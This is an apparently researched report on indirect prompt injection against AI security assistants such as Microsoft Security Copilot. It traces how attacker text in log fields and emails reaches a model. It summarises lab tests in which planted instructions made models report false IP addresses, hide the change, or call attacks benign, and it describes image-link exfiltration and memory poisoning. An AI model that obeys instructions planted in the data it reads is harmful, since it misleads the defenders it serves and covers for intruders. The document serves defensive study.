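# Prompt injection against AI security assistants that can read an organisation's security data

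## How security teams use AI assistants, and how attacker text reaches them

A security assistant is a language model connected to an organisation's security data, including its logs, mail, identity records and monitoring data from its computers. Vendors often call it a copilot. Security teams use it to summarise, classify or investigate alerts, and much of the text in an alert comes from whoever triggered it. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a log line or an email, and a model that reads them may act on them as though the security team had written them. This is called indirect prompt injection.

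### The team and its data

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Larger companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure run their own or hire one as a service. Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* divides the work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts (deciding whether each one is a real attack and how urgent it is), investigating the alerts that matter, and responding to the real attacks.

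Most of the data passes through a security information and event management (SIEM) system. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM collects logs that would otherwise be scattered across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and applies rules and filters. When something matches, it alerts the team.

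The most important records here are endpoint, identity and mail data. Endpoint data from laptops and servers covers the programs that ran, the files those programs touched and the commands people typed. Identity data covers logins, failed logins and account changes. Mail data includes senders, recipients, subjects and attachment names, and products that look for phishing also read the messages themselves. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff surveyed said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named user reports.

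Security teams usually get too many alerts. A SIEM with loose rules produces many false positives, and the Australian guidance warns that tired analysts then miss real attacks or get to them late. This overload is the main argument for using an AI assistant. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, and 38% used vendors' products without customising them. These figures include older machine-learning tools, so they overstate how many teams use a language model to read their alerts.

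Analysts use language models for fairly routine tasks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study in one organisation, where 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31%, concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and another 22% concerned writing and editing text. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations and found a similar split: people valued the models for reports and summaries, and most rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Summaries still carry risk, because an analyst with many alerts waiting may use them to decide which alerts to open.

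### One alert, from web request to summary

In a hypothetical attack, an outsider runs a program that tries stolen passwords on the web portal where a company's staff file expenses. Each request includes a User-Agent, a line of text that normally gives the browser's name and version, though the sender can write anything there. The attacker writes a sentence claiming that the traffic is part of an approved security test and asking the reader to report it as harmless.

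The web server writes a log line for every request, with the time, the sender's network address, the page, the username, the result and the User-Agent exactly as it arrived. Sixty login attempts fail before the next one gets into the account of an employee in the finance department.

The server forwards its log to the SIEM, which splits each line into named fields and stores them without changing the words. The outsider's sentence is now in the company's own security records, in the "User-Agent" field.

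One of the SIEM's rules fires an alert when more than fifty failed logins from a single address within ten minutes are followed by a successful one. The rule counts events and ignores the User-Agent, so the planted sentence doesn't affect it. The alert fires correctly, and the planted sentence causes trouble only afterwards.

An analyst opens the alert and asks the assistant for a summary. In more automated set-ups, the alert triggers the request. The assistant retrieves related records, such as other requests from the same address, the employee's recent logins, alerts from her laptop, and perhaps her recent mail. Its read scope is the set of records it can retrieve during a given task. Some assistants fetch records with a database query. Others search for the stored passages that most resemble the analyst's question and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

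Planted text can only work if the assistant's search retrieves it. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a laboratory test of a log summariser, recorded no successful attacks in the conditions where the search failed to return the poisoned line. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can make a log line resemble the analyst's question. For example, if an attacker causes failed logins, an analyst who asks about failed logins will get the lines they produced.

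Next the assistant's software builds the prompt, the single piece of text that the model receives. The prompt begins with the vendor's standing instructions, which might describe the model's job and the format of its answer. The analyst's request comes next, followed by the records. Every line that the password program produced contains the outsider's sentence.

The model writes a summary of the alert for the analyst to read. The summary should report the failed logins, the successful login, and the strange User-Agent, whose text about a security test is itself a sign of an attack. A bad summary attributes the whole alert to an approved test. The company's software may also copy the summary into a ticket or an escalation tool, where the next person sees the conclusion without the supporting log lines.

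An outside attacker does not need an account on the assistant or need to know which product the company bought. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) assumes only this level of access in its laboratory work. Its attacker is remote, has no credentials and knows that a language model reads the logs, but has never seen the model's prompt. The paper also notes how easy delivery is. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for somebody's assistant to fetch it, whereas here the request that carries the break-in attempt also carries the planted text. The defender deliberately stores both.

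### Why the model has no firm boundary

A language model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers by repeatedly predicting the next token. The vendor's instructions, the analyst's question and the log lines all arrive in that one sequence. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together".

SQL injection looks much like prompt injection. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into the command it sends to the database. Programmers can prevent this completely by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database cannot run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that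 the comparison misleads people because a language model has no such separation and only ever predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete fix for prompt injection.

Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting tags around untrusted text and telling the model not to obey anything inside them, or by training the model to give the operator's words priority. These measures help, but how much varies a good deal with the model, the wording and the task. A model protected this way usually disregards instructions in a log, whereas a database with parameterised queries cannot run commands contained in the values it is given.

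An assistant in a SOC has to read text that looks like an attack closely, because that text is evidence. It must use the text to work out what the attacker did without following any instructions in it. A tool that answers questions about holiday bookings could delete such text and lose little.

Willison, a software developer, coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In most early examples, users typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't enter instructions directly but hides them in material that an application later retrieves for someone else. The model then follows those instructions when it processes the material.

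Greshake and colleagues showed prompt injection working on a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on their own GPT-4 test applications. When a user opened a web page beside the Bing Chat sidebar, invisible text on the page could redirect the model. The paper lists email to automated spam detectors as another route for such text. It also names Microsoft's Security Copilot, then newly announced, among the products that companies were releasing without adequate safeguards, but the researchers did not test Security Copilot.

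Practitioners have since heard of prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of five risks they gave interviewees to discuss, because they wanted to talk about consequences rather than attack techniques, but the interviewees kept raising it.

### The fields that an outsider can write

An attacker-controlled field is a part of a log, email or alert whose text an outsider can choose. The User-Agent is the standard example, but there are many others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* recommends that organisations collect web query logs, DNS records (DNS turns names such as example.com into network addresses), failed logins, User-Agents from remote-access systems, and the senders, subjects and attachment names of emails. This is sound advice for catching intruders, but it also means that a SIEM set up according to good practice holds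 a lot of text that outsiders wrote.

| Field | Who can write it | Does the writer need a login? |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent | Anyone who can send a web request to a public server | No |
| URL | The same people, who choose the path and the query that follow the server's name | No |
| Attempted username | Anyone who can reach a login page, since systems log failed attempts too | No |
| DNS name | Anyone who queries the organisation's public DNS servers, or who registers a domain and gets an employee's computer to look it up | No |
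| Email body | Anyone who can send mail to the organisation | No |
| Email headers | The sender, for the subject, the display name and any extra headers; mail servers add others on the way | No |
| File name | The sender, for an attachment; for a file on a company computer, somebody who can already save files there | No for an attachment; usually yes for a file on a company computer |

The fields differ in how much attacker text they can hold. An email body can hold pages of text, while a DNS name is limited to 253 characters and normally contains no spaces. Attackers can't write in the timestamp, result code or rule name, because the defender's systems fill those in. An attacker who has already broken into a machine can also write to other fields, especially the command lines that endpoint software records. The GPT-4 queries suggest that analysts often want a model to explain those command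 lines.

### What an attacker can gain

The recorded prompt injections served three different aims, and each aim requires something different from the system around the model.

Verdict manipulation means making the assistant misreport an attack, for example by calling it benign or leaving it out of a summary. This was the goal of the outsider at the expenses portal. It works only if the planted text reaches the prompt and a person or automatic rule relies on the answer. The assistant needs no tools, and no data has to leave the company. Pandey and Bhujang study only this goal, using a model limited to labelling events, summarising them and recommending a response. They argue that the manipulation is still serious because a false summary can delay containment or stop an alert from reaching the people who would act on it.

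The damage from a false verdict depends on how often analysts check it. Thurner and colleagues found in interviews that practitioners were becoming less worried about false positives, the old complaint about SOC tools, and more worried about attacks that a team misses because it relies on the model. The interviews can't show how often that happens, but they suggest that practitioners don't expect human review to catch everything.

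An attacker can steal data through the assistant only if the planted text reaches the prompt, the assistant can read something worth stealing, and there is an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data the assistant has read can reach an outsider. Microsoft's *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes several such channels, including one that uses images. The planted text instructs the model to find some piece of the user's data and include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the data, disguised as part of a file path. When the answer appears on screen, the user's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

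A link works similarly, but someone has to click it. An assistant with tools may be able to send data out directly, for instance by writing to a public code repository. Microsoft also counts it as a leak if an outsider can only observe whether the assistant used a tool, which reveals one bit at a time. The data a security assistant can read can be very valuable, since it may include mail, identity records and endpoint data from the whole organisation. How much of this a given product can read depends on its permissions.

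Unauthorised action means getting the assistant to make a change, such as closing an alert, disabling an account, sending a message or running a command. The assistant needs a tool that can make the change, and either the authority to use it without asking or a person who approves the request without realising it is malicious. The attack doesn't require confidential data or an outbound channel. For example, an attacker benefits from getting the on-call analyst's account disabled, even without reading any records. Of the three aims, only theft needs both read access to useful data and an outbound channel.

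David C relates prompt injection to an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools, because a successful injection may amount to that. One attack can also serve more than one aim. An assistant that sends an email on an attacker's instructions has taken an unauthorised action, and if the email sends company data to the attacker, it is also theft.

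Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A security assistant needs private data to be useful, and the alerts it reads are full of text from outsiders. Designers can narrow what the assistant can read, but it can more easily do without external communication. Willison lists over a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

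That kind of repair stops the data from leaving but leaves the planted text in the prompt. Even with every outbound channel shut, the analyst could still read that the break-in at the expenses portal was an approved test.

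## Microsoft Security Copilot: what it can read and on whose authority

The damage an attacker can do by misleading a security assistant depends on which records the assistant can read and whose permissions it uses. Microsoft publishes a fair amount about both for Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams. Analysts use it through a chat window on its own site or inside products such as Microsoft Defender. Many more organisations gained access in 2026 through Microsoft 365 E5, a subscription for large organisations. Microsoft (2026) scheduled that rollout for 20 April to 30 June.

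Microsoft changed its product names later in the year. On 17 November it announced Perception, a system of AI agents that simulate attacks, investigate alerts and fix weaknesses, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Microsoft previously sold its security agents under the Security Copilot name, which much of its documentation still uses. It now describes Perception as "AI that acts" and Security Copilot as "AI that assists", and prices them separately.

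### The data and the queries

Security Copilot gets its data from other products through plugins. Most of the data relevant to this report comes from five Microsoft products. Sentinel is Microsoft's SIEM. Defender covers computers, accounts, email and applications. Entra manages accounts and sign-ins, Intune manages devices and the policies on them, and Purview raises alerts when sensitive data may be leaving the organisation or an employee may be misusing it.

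Microsoft's documentation includes sample questions that ask Entra for a named user's full details, registered devices and recent risky sign-ins. Security Copilot also has plugins for other companies' products, including the Splunk SIEM and the ServiceNow ticketing system, and for public websites.

Security Copilot handles some requests with ready-made functions. For example, an analyst can give the number of an incident (a group of related alerts) and ask for a summary or a list of the devices involved. For open-ended questions, Security Copilot has to write a database query. Microsoft's *Describe Security Copilot plugins* covers two plugins that turn a plain-language question into KQL, the query language that Defender and Sentinel use. Security Copilot can run the query automatically, or the analyst can edit it first.

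In the expenses-portal attack, the analyst might ask where else the finance employee had signed in that week. The model would write a query that names the table of sign-ins, the employee's account and the dates. Sentinel would run the query and return the matching rows, which the model would use to write an answer. A different query could return another employee's sign-ins or data from a different table. The assistant can read anything that the permissions attached to the query allow, even if the analyst didn't ask about it.

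### Whose permissions the assistant uses

When an analyst asks a question, Security Copilot normally has delegated access, meaning it uses the analyst's own rights. Microsoft calls this on-behalf-of authentication. The analyst signs in, Security Copilot requests the records under her identity, and the product that holds them applies her usual permissions.

Microsoft says that "Security Copilot doesn't go beyond the access you have." Security Copilot has two roles of its own, owner and contributor, and according to Microsoft neither gives access to security data. A contributor also needs a role such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader to see Sentinel incidents, and an Intune role such as Endpoint Security Manager to see devices and policies in Intune.

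Microsoft says that if a plugin has its own sign-in settings, Security Copilot uses those instead of on-behalf-of access, which relies on the analyst's permissions. Some plugins for other companies' products use an API key, a password for software. If that key gives access to more data than the analyst is allowed to read, the assistant can read that data too. Security Copilot also checks permissions when it produces an answer but not again when a colleague opens a link to the session, so a colleague without Intune access can read an answer built from Intune data. The colleague must still belong to the organisation and have access to Security Copilot.

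Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which roles give access to Defender data. According to the plugin guide, a user's Security Copilot role also determines how much Defender data they can see, and they need no other role. The authentication guide treats Defender as having its own roles, like Sentinel and Intune. An administrator would have to test an ordinary contributor account to find out which is right.

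Delegated access doesn't suit an agent that starts work without a user's request. Such an agent can have its own account, called an agent identity, with rights that don't depend on who is asking. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes three ways for an agent to sign in: with its own rights, on behalf of a user, or through a user account created for the agent. Each agent identity has its own permissions, but several agents can share a "blueprint" that holds their credentials. An attacker who steals those credentials may therefore gain control of every agent created from the blueprint.

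Administrators can also run some agents under an ordinary employee's account. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, a guide to one of the Purview agents, recommends an agent identity instead, because it keeps the agent's permissions separate from any administrator's credentials. This separation reduces the damage if someone takes over the administrator's account.

### The Phishing Triage Agent

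The Phishing Triage Agent decides whether emails that employees report are phishing. By May 2026 Microsoft had renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts. Perception has an "Alert Triage Agent", which may be the same product, but neither Business Standard's report nor Microsoft's Perception page makes clear whether it is. The permissions below are those Microsoft documented in May, before the November launch, and it may have changed them since.

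The agent starts when an employee reports an email and Defender raises an alert named "Email reported by user as malware or phish". It ignores alerts that the organisation's rules have already resolved. Nobody on the security team has to open the email or ask for a summary first. An attacker can therefore reach the agent by sending an email suspicious enough that an employee reports it.

Microsoft lists several things the agent examines:

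- the body of the email;
- attached files and links, which it opens in a safe environment to see what they do;
- screenshots of the email, linked pages and some types of file;
- Microsoft's threat intelligence, which includes information about known attacks;
- related activity in the organisation's other security data.

The sender writes the email, makes the attachments and may control the linked web pages. Instructions could therefore reach the agent as text in a picture or on a web page, and a filter that checked only the body of the email would miss them.

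For this work the agent needs five permissions:

| Permission | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|
| Security Copilot (read) | Using Security Copilot's functions |
| Security data basics (read) | Reading alerts and incidents |
| Alerts (manage) | Classifying an alert and keeping track of its state |
| Email & collaboration metadata (read) | Reading information about reported emails |
| Email & collaboration content (read) | Reading the content of reported emails |

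The administrator also grants access to the data in Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email protection product. For cloud and identity alerts, the agent needs only the first three permissions, applied to other Defender products.

The right-hand column gives Microsoft's reasons for the permissions, but these reasons do not limit what the permissions allow. The agent uses the last permission to read reported emails, but it is unclear from the documentation whether the permission also covers emails that nobody reported. That is probably the most important thing to check for an organisation worried about data theft. Microsoft also says the agent can search "across all available security data sources", and what is available depends on the role the administrator assigns.

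Microsoft recommends creating a new agent identity with only the permissions the agent needs. The administrator can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Because the agent works in the background for long periods, such an account can't use Microsoft's system for granting privileges temporarily and has to hold them at all times.

The agent can change less than it can read. It assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident and records a verdict. If it decides the email is malicious, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it decides the email is harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. None of its five permissions lets it delete mail, block a sender or disable an account.

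This makes verdict manipulation the obvious risk. If an email tricks the agent into classifying it as harmless, the agent can close the alert before anyone on the security team reads it. Microsoft says in its Q&A on six early Security Copilot agents, including this one, that none of them takes irreversible actions and that a change to an alert's status is easy to reverse. That is true, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and analysts have little reason to check an alert already resolved as a false positive.

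On the incident page, analysts can see the agent's verdict, its reasons and the evidence it treated as important. Another screen shows its steps as a diagram, and the audit logs in Purview record what it did. Microsoft tells organisations to give the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent, so that they can check the evidence it used.

The same system produces both the verdict and the explanation, so if planted text misled the agent about the email, the explanation may repeat the attacker's story. The diagram may not help much. In the six-agent document, which dates from the preview, Microsoft says the diagram shows the name, duration and completion status of each step, but not the details of what the agent did. An analyst who suspects a wrong verdict has to go back to the email itself.

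An analyst who disagrees can change the classification and explain why. By default, Microsoft keeps the explanation only as a record. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, the agent turns the explanation into a "lesson", shows a preview, and checks whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent applies it to similar future emails. An analyst can do this once per alert, and only for email alerts. A Security Administrator can later reject a lesson, and the agent then stops using it.

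A bad lesson can do more harm than a bad verdict because it also affects later emails. Microsoft recognises that someone could poison the agent's memory, and lets administrators decide who may give feedback and edit or delete what the agent has stored. Honest feedback can also do harm. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells the agent not to flag emails from a training company unless a link leads to malware. If an attacker later took over the company's mail, the agent might follow that lesson and let through a message asking staff for their passwords, because the message contains no malware.

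### What the combined records are worth to an intruder

The triage agent reads a small part of the data an analyst can request through Security Copilot. An intruder who has broken into one laptop usually knows little about the rest of the network, and even less about what the security team has noticed. The records available through Security Copilot could reveal both.

Open investigations are probably the most useful data to an intruder in the short term. The Sentinel plugin can list the latest incidents and the ones assigned to a particular analyst. An intruder who could read them would learn whether the security team had spotted the break-in and which machines the team had linked to it. The intruder could then abandon those machines and keep using the others.

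Detection rules show which activities will raise an alert, and the gaps in their coverage are even more valuable. In a press release, the security company Inspira Enterprise (2026) announced a Security Copilot agent that identifies these gaps by comparing an organisation's rules with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Defenders use the list of gaps to decide which rules to write next, but an intruder could use it to choose techniques that the organisation wouldn't detect.

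Entra's records help an intruder find the administrators, whose accounts have the most access, and the devices they use. Vulnerability data shows where a known attack would still work. One of Microsoft's early agents groups machines that need a particular patch, and the same list would save an intruder from scanning the network, which often triggers alerts.

Logs sometimes contain secrets as well. If an administrator types a password or access key in a command, endpoint software may record the whole command. An intruder could use a working password to get in immediately, whereas most of the other records are useful for planning.

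A person with the right roles and enough time could get all of this from the separate products. Security Copilot makes it quicker, because the model can find the relevant records and condense them into a few lines. Condensing would also help an attacker get the data out, because a web address that loads an image can hold the names of ten administrators but not a month of sign-in logs. These are inferences from what the records contain, not from any known theft through Security Copilot.

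### The confused deputy

David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions. The textbook example is a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler can write to the billing file because it records what each user owes there. It also lets users name a file for its debugging output. If a user who isn't allowed to change the billing file names that file, the compiler overwrites the billing records. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission to write to the file.

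The usual fix is to have the user supply permission for the output file along with its name. The compiler then uses its own rights for billing and the user's rights for the output. This works because the compiler can identify the source of each request.

A language model can't reliably separate its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. Suppose an analyst asks Security Copilot to summarise a reported email, and the sender has included an instruction to list administrators. If the model follows that instruction, its request to Entra carries the analyst's identity, and Entra can't distinguish it from a request she made herself.

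Defenders of delegated access reasonably point out that the assistant adds no rights the analyst lacked. If she can't read Intune records, an attacker can't get them through her session either. Security Copilot also doesn't need an all-powerful account of its own, which attackers would be tempted to steal. This is an advantage over an assistant that can read everything and relies on the model to restrict what each person sees.

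But the reply compares the assistant only with the analyst and leaves out the attacker. An attacker who could read none of the organisation's records before sending the email may, after a successful injection, be able to direct searches through everything the analyst's existing permissions cover. Microsoft lists "unintended actions using the user's credentials" among the possible effects of indirect prompt injection.

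How much this matters depends on how much more the analyst is allowed to read than the task requires. Summarising one phishing email requires the email and perhaps some related sign-ins, but a senior analyst may have access to every alert in the company, because the next case could be about anything. The gap is wider still for administrators. People with certain powerful roles, including Global Administrator and Security Administrator, automatically get owner access to Security Copilot, and any session they open runs with their rights. Microsoft advises organisations not to assign the Security Administrator role just so that someone can use Security Copilot.

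An agent identity can reduce the gap. With the five permissions in the table, the Phishing Triage Agent can read far less than a senior analyst, and it doesn't use an administrator's rights. However, it runs whenever an employee reports an email, with no analyst watching, so an attacker gets more chances but gains less from each successful attack. If an administrator connects the agent to a powerful user account, the attacker gets the extra chances and can also gain more from each one. An agent identity with narrow permissions therefore seems safer than delegated access for routine triage, provided the organisation keeps them narrow.

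The risk is greater with Perception because some of its agents can contain a threat or change a system's defences as well as read about them. Microsoft says they ask for approval before critical actions. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) points out that customers have to work out which actions need approval and how tightly they can restrict each agent. The article also reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker can steer an authorised agent by tampering with the descriptions of the tools it uses. Like the compiler, but with more valuable rights, the agent then misuses its own authority, disclosing data or taking the wrong action through tool calls that look legitimate.

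### Known flaws in Security Copilot

The public catalogue of software flaws (CVE) appears to have no entry for prompt injection in Security Copilot itself. A flaw could still exist, because searches can miss things, particularly a weakness that a researcher described only in a talk or a blog post.

Microsoft publishes CVEs for its other copilots. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a command-injection flaw in its office assistant that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Another entry, for an information leak in Microsoft Copilot, states that customers don't need to take any action. Since Microsoft sometimes issues a CVE even when customers have nothing to install, the lack of one for Security Copilot is slight evidence that no such flaw has been found in it.

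A lack of CVEs for prompt injection in Security Copilot is only weak evidence that it is secure, because some reports never become CVEs. The security company LevelBlue told Microsoft about an injection through Windows log files, and Microsoft decided that it did not meet the threshold for immediate repair. Outside researchers may also have tested Security Copilot less than the office and consumer copilots, because a useful test requires a paid subscription and realistic security data for a whole organisation. Microsoft says it tested the security of its early agents with a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, but the document that mentions the exercise gives no results.

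The lack of a CVE could therefore reflect strong defences, or weaknesses that nobody has looked for or that Microsoft judged too minor to list. It does not show how often Security Copilot would follow an instruction in a log or an email.

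## Log entries that change what the summary says

Researchers have tested planted log text on simple assistants that they built themselves. In 2025 Tom Neaves, a consultant at LevelBlue, got three models to report a false source address. Pandey and Bhujang later measured how often planted text misleads one model and how much four common defences help. These were all laboratory tests, and none involved a commercial security assistant.

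### A false source address

Neaves published his first two tests in September 2025, in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*. He published the third in January 2026, in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, after reporting part of it to Microsoft. In each test he gave a model two sentences of standing instructions to help security analysts identify threats and to summarise the logs provided. He then gave it one log entry containing planted text.

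The first entry recorded a web request. Neaves used the User-Agent field to tell the model to replace the request's source IP address with a different one and not to mention the change. The model's summary contained the false address and only the normal browser details from the User-Agent, so an analyst reading it would have seen no trace of the planted text. The instruction also worked when he put it in the requested URL, which an attacker can do from an ordinary browser.

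The second test used a different model and SSH, a common way to log in to a server remotely. Neaves put the instruction in the username of a failed login. The summary showed a failed login for "root", the administrator account, from the false address.

The third test imitated an internal network in which many Windows machines send events to a SIEM. Windows records each failed login with the account name and domain that the person entered. Neaves expected these fields to be too short for a prompt injection, because the documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters. He tried a 30-character name, and Windows logged all of it. He then put 120 characters in each field, and Windows logged all 240. He didn't look for the upper limit.

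He used the username to tell the model to name a payroll computer as the source of the login and give a false address for it. He used the domain to tell it not to disclose any changes. The model did both. Its summary described the domain as unspecified, although that field held part of his instructions, and recommended that the analyst check the false address for malicious activity. An attacker could use this to send the security team to the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

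Analysts use the source address to decide how to respond. In the attack on the expenses portal, an analyst might search the SIEM for other requests from the address in the summary, find none, and conclude that the attacker did nothing else. She might also block that address, which could cut off an innocent user and leave the attacker connected. The SIEM still holds the right address, so she would find the mistake if she opened the original record. Ordinary software could also catch it by comparing the addresses in the summary with the address field in the record.

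Neaves told Microsoft about the long usernames and domains before he published the third test, in case the company had overlooked them. Microsoft judged that this report fell short of its threshold for immediate servicing. For Windows, servicing means a security update or official guidance, as BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (2018) explains, and Microsoft may leave other flaws for the next version. In its draft policy, Microsoft asked whether a flaw breaks a security promise the company has committed to defending and whether it is severe enough, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018). A long username in a log doesn't obviously break such a promise, because Windows still refuses the login.

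We can infer little from the decision about how Microsoft's own assistants would treat planted text, because Neaves had reported how Windows fills in a log field, and Microsoft classifies the severity of flaws in AI systems separately.

His tests show that planted text can change a summary, but not how often. He published one output for each piece of planted text and did not say how many attempts he made. He also removed the models' names, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or check whether the models were current. His standing instructions did not warn the model that logs might contain hostile text, and he gave it one entry to summarise, with no other entries alongside it. A commercial product might do better, although researchers have shown a comparable flaw in one that summarises logs, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist.

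### Measuring how often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang provide the success rates that Neaves's tests lack. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and generated artificial logs with the same kinds of fields as two public security datasets. Each condition had 200 logs, of which 120 recorded well-known types of attack, such as SQL injection, attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and data hidden in DNS queries. They planted text in one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each attack log and left the other 80 logs unchanged.

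They compared four types of planted text:

- **Direct override:** an order to ignore earlier instructions and call the event benign.
- **False authority:** a note that claims to come from someone senior in the security team, who has supposedly approved the activity.
- **Forged structure:** text that imitates the end of the log data and then gives a final verdict, as though the analysis were already complete.
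- **Fake encoding:** an order with a label in front that makes it look like encoded data. The order itself was in plain English, so this says nothing about instructions that really are encoded.

The model labelled each log, summarised it, or recommended a response. For labels, Pandey and Bhujang counted an injection as successful if the model called a malicious log benign. For recommendations, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or not escalating. For summaries, it succeeded if the summary followed the planted instruction, left out the attack recorded in the log, or concluded that the activity was harmless when the log contradicted this.

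They ran every combination of planted text and task under four set-ups. The first had no defence. The program pasted the log fields into the user's message, and the standing instructions only told the model its role. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a marker before the model saw them. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter, and forced the model's output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

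Direct overrides did not get the model to label any of the 120 malicious logs benign under any of the four set-ups, and their success rate on the other two tasks was never above 15%. Fake encoding never worked. The table gives the success rates for the two types that worked.

| Planted text and task | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
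| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious logs per condition, the margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points for most of these figures. The fall from 96% to 27% is clearly real, but the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance.

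When the model had to choose a label, tags were very effective against false authority but had almost no effect on forged structure. This is plausible because forged structure attacks the boundary the tags are supposed to mark. The filter did much better against forged structure in summaries and recommendations, perhaps because the fake endings contained phrases it recognised. An attacker who knew about the filter could try different wording, which Pandey and Bhujang did not test.

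### What the average leaves out

Across all tasks and types of planted text, the average attack success rate was 26.6% with no defence, 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter added and 11.8% with fixed output. Pandey and Bhujang therefore call fixed output their strongest defence.

Half of the results in that average come from direct overrides and fake encoding, which hardly ever worked, so an attacker has no reason to keep using them. Averaging only the six rows in the table gives an attack success rate of 50.5% with no defence, 33.2% with tags, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with fixed output. On this measure the filter and fixed output are about equally good, but attacks still succeed more than a fifth of the time with either one.

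The two defences might work better together, since the filter changes what the model reads and the fixed output limits what it can answer. The study has no result for that combination.

Oddly, false authority worked better on labels when the output was fixed. The success rate was 15% with tags alone and 33% with tags and fixed output, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model still reads the false claim and is more likely to defer to it when forced to make a "binary choice". However, their description of the method lists three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), and they did not test this explanation.

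The result has other possible explanations. The researchers applied the fixed form after the model had answered, so the program that converted answers into labels may have misread some of them. The prompt's wording may also have differed between the two set-ups. Reading the original answers for the logs that changed from malicious to benign would probably settle the question. Until someone does that, the result is a reason to test a fixed set of labels before relying on it, but not evidence that fixed labels generally make models more vulnerable to prompt injection.

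### Why summaries fail more often than labels

When the model had no defence, planted text misled it on 38% of summaries and 21% of labels, averaged over the four types. Forged structure accounts for the difference, succeeding on 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. False authority succeeded more often on labels than on summaries until the researchers added tags.

To get a label wrong, the model has to classify a recognisable attack as benign. A summary involves many smaller decisions about which facts to include, how serious to make them sound and what to conclude, and an attacker can succeed by influencing any of them. A summary of the expenses-portal attack could list the failed logins accurately and still mislead the analyst by leaving out the successful one.

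Forged structure also suits summarisation, because a model normally repeats the conclusions of the document it is summarising, and the planted text supplies one. In one example from Pandey and Bhujang, the log contained an obvious SQL injection attempt, but the model reported routine traffic, apparently because it treated the attacker's verdict as the result of an earlier analysis.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted a label as a failure only if it was "benign" but allowed a summary to fail in several ways. Counting changes from "malicious" to "suspicious" would have made the label failures somewhat higher, though the researchers report that such downgrades were rare. The broader definition is still right for summaries, because an analyst who never learns of an attack can't respond to it.

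*The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different laboratory test. Nakajima, who works on incident response at NTT DATA, asked an AI agent to look for suspicious scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Nakajima had planted an instruction in one task for the agent to report that it had found no threat. In this scenario the attacker has already broken into the computer, unlike the outsider at the expenses portal.

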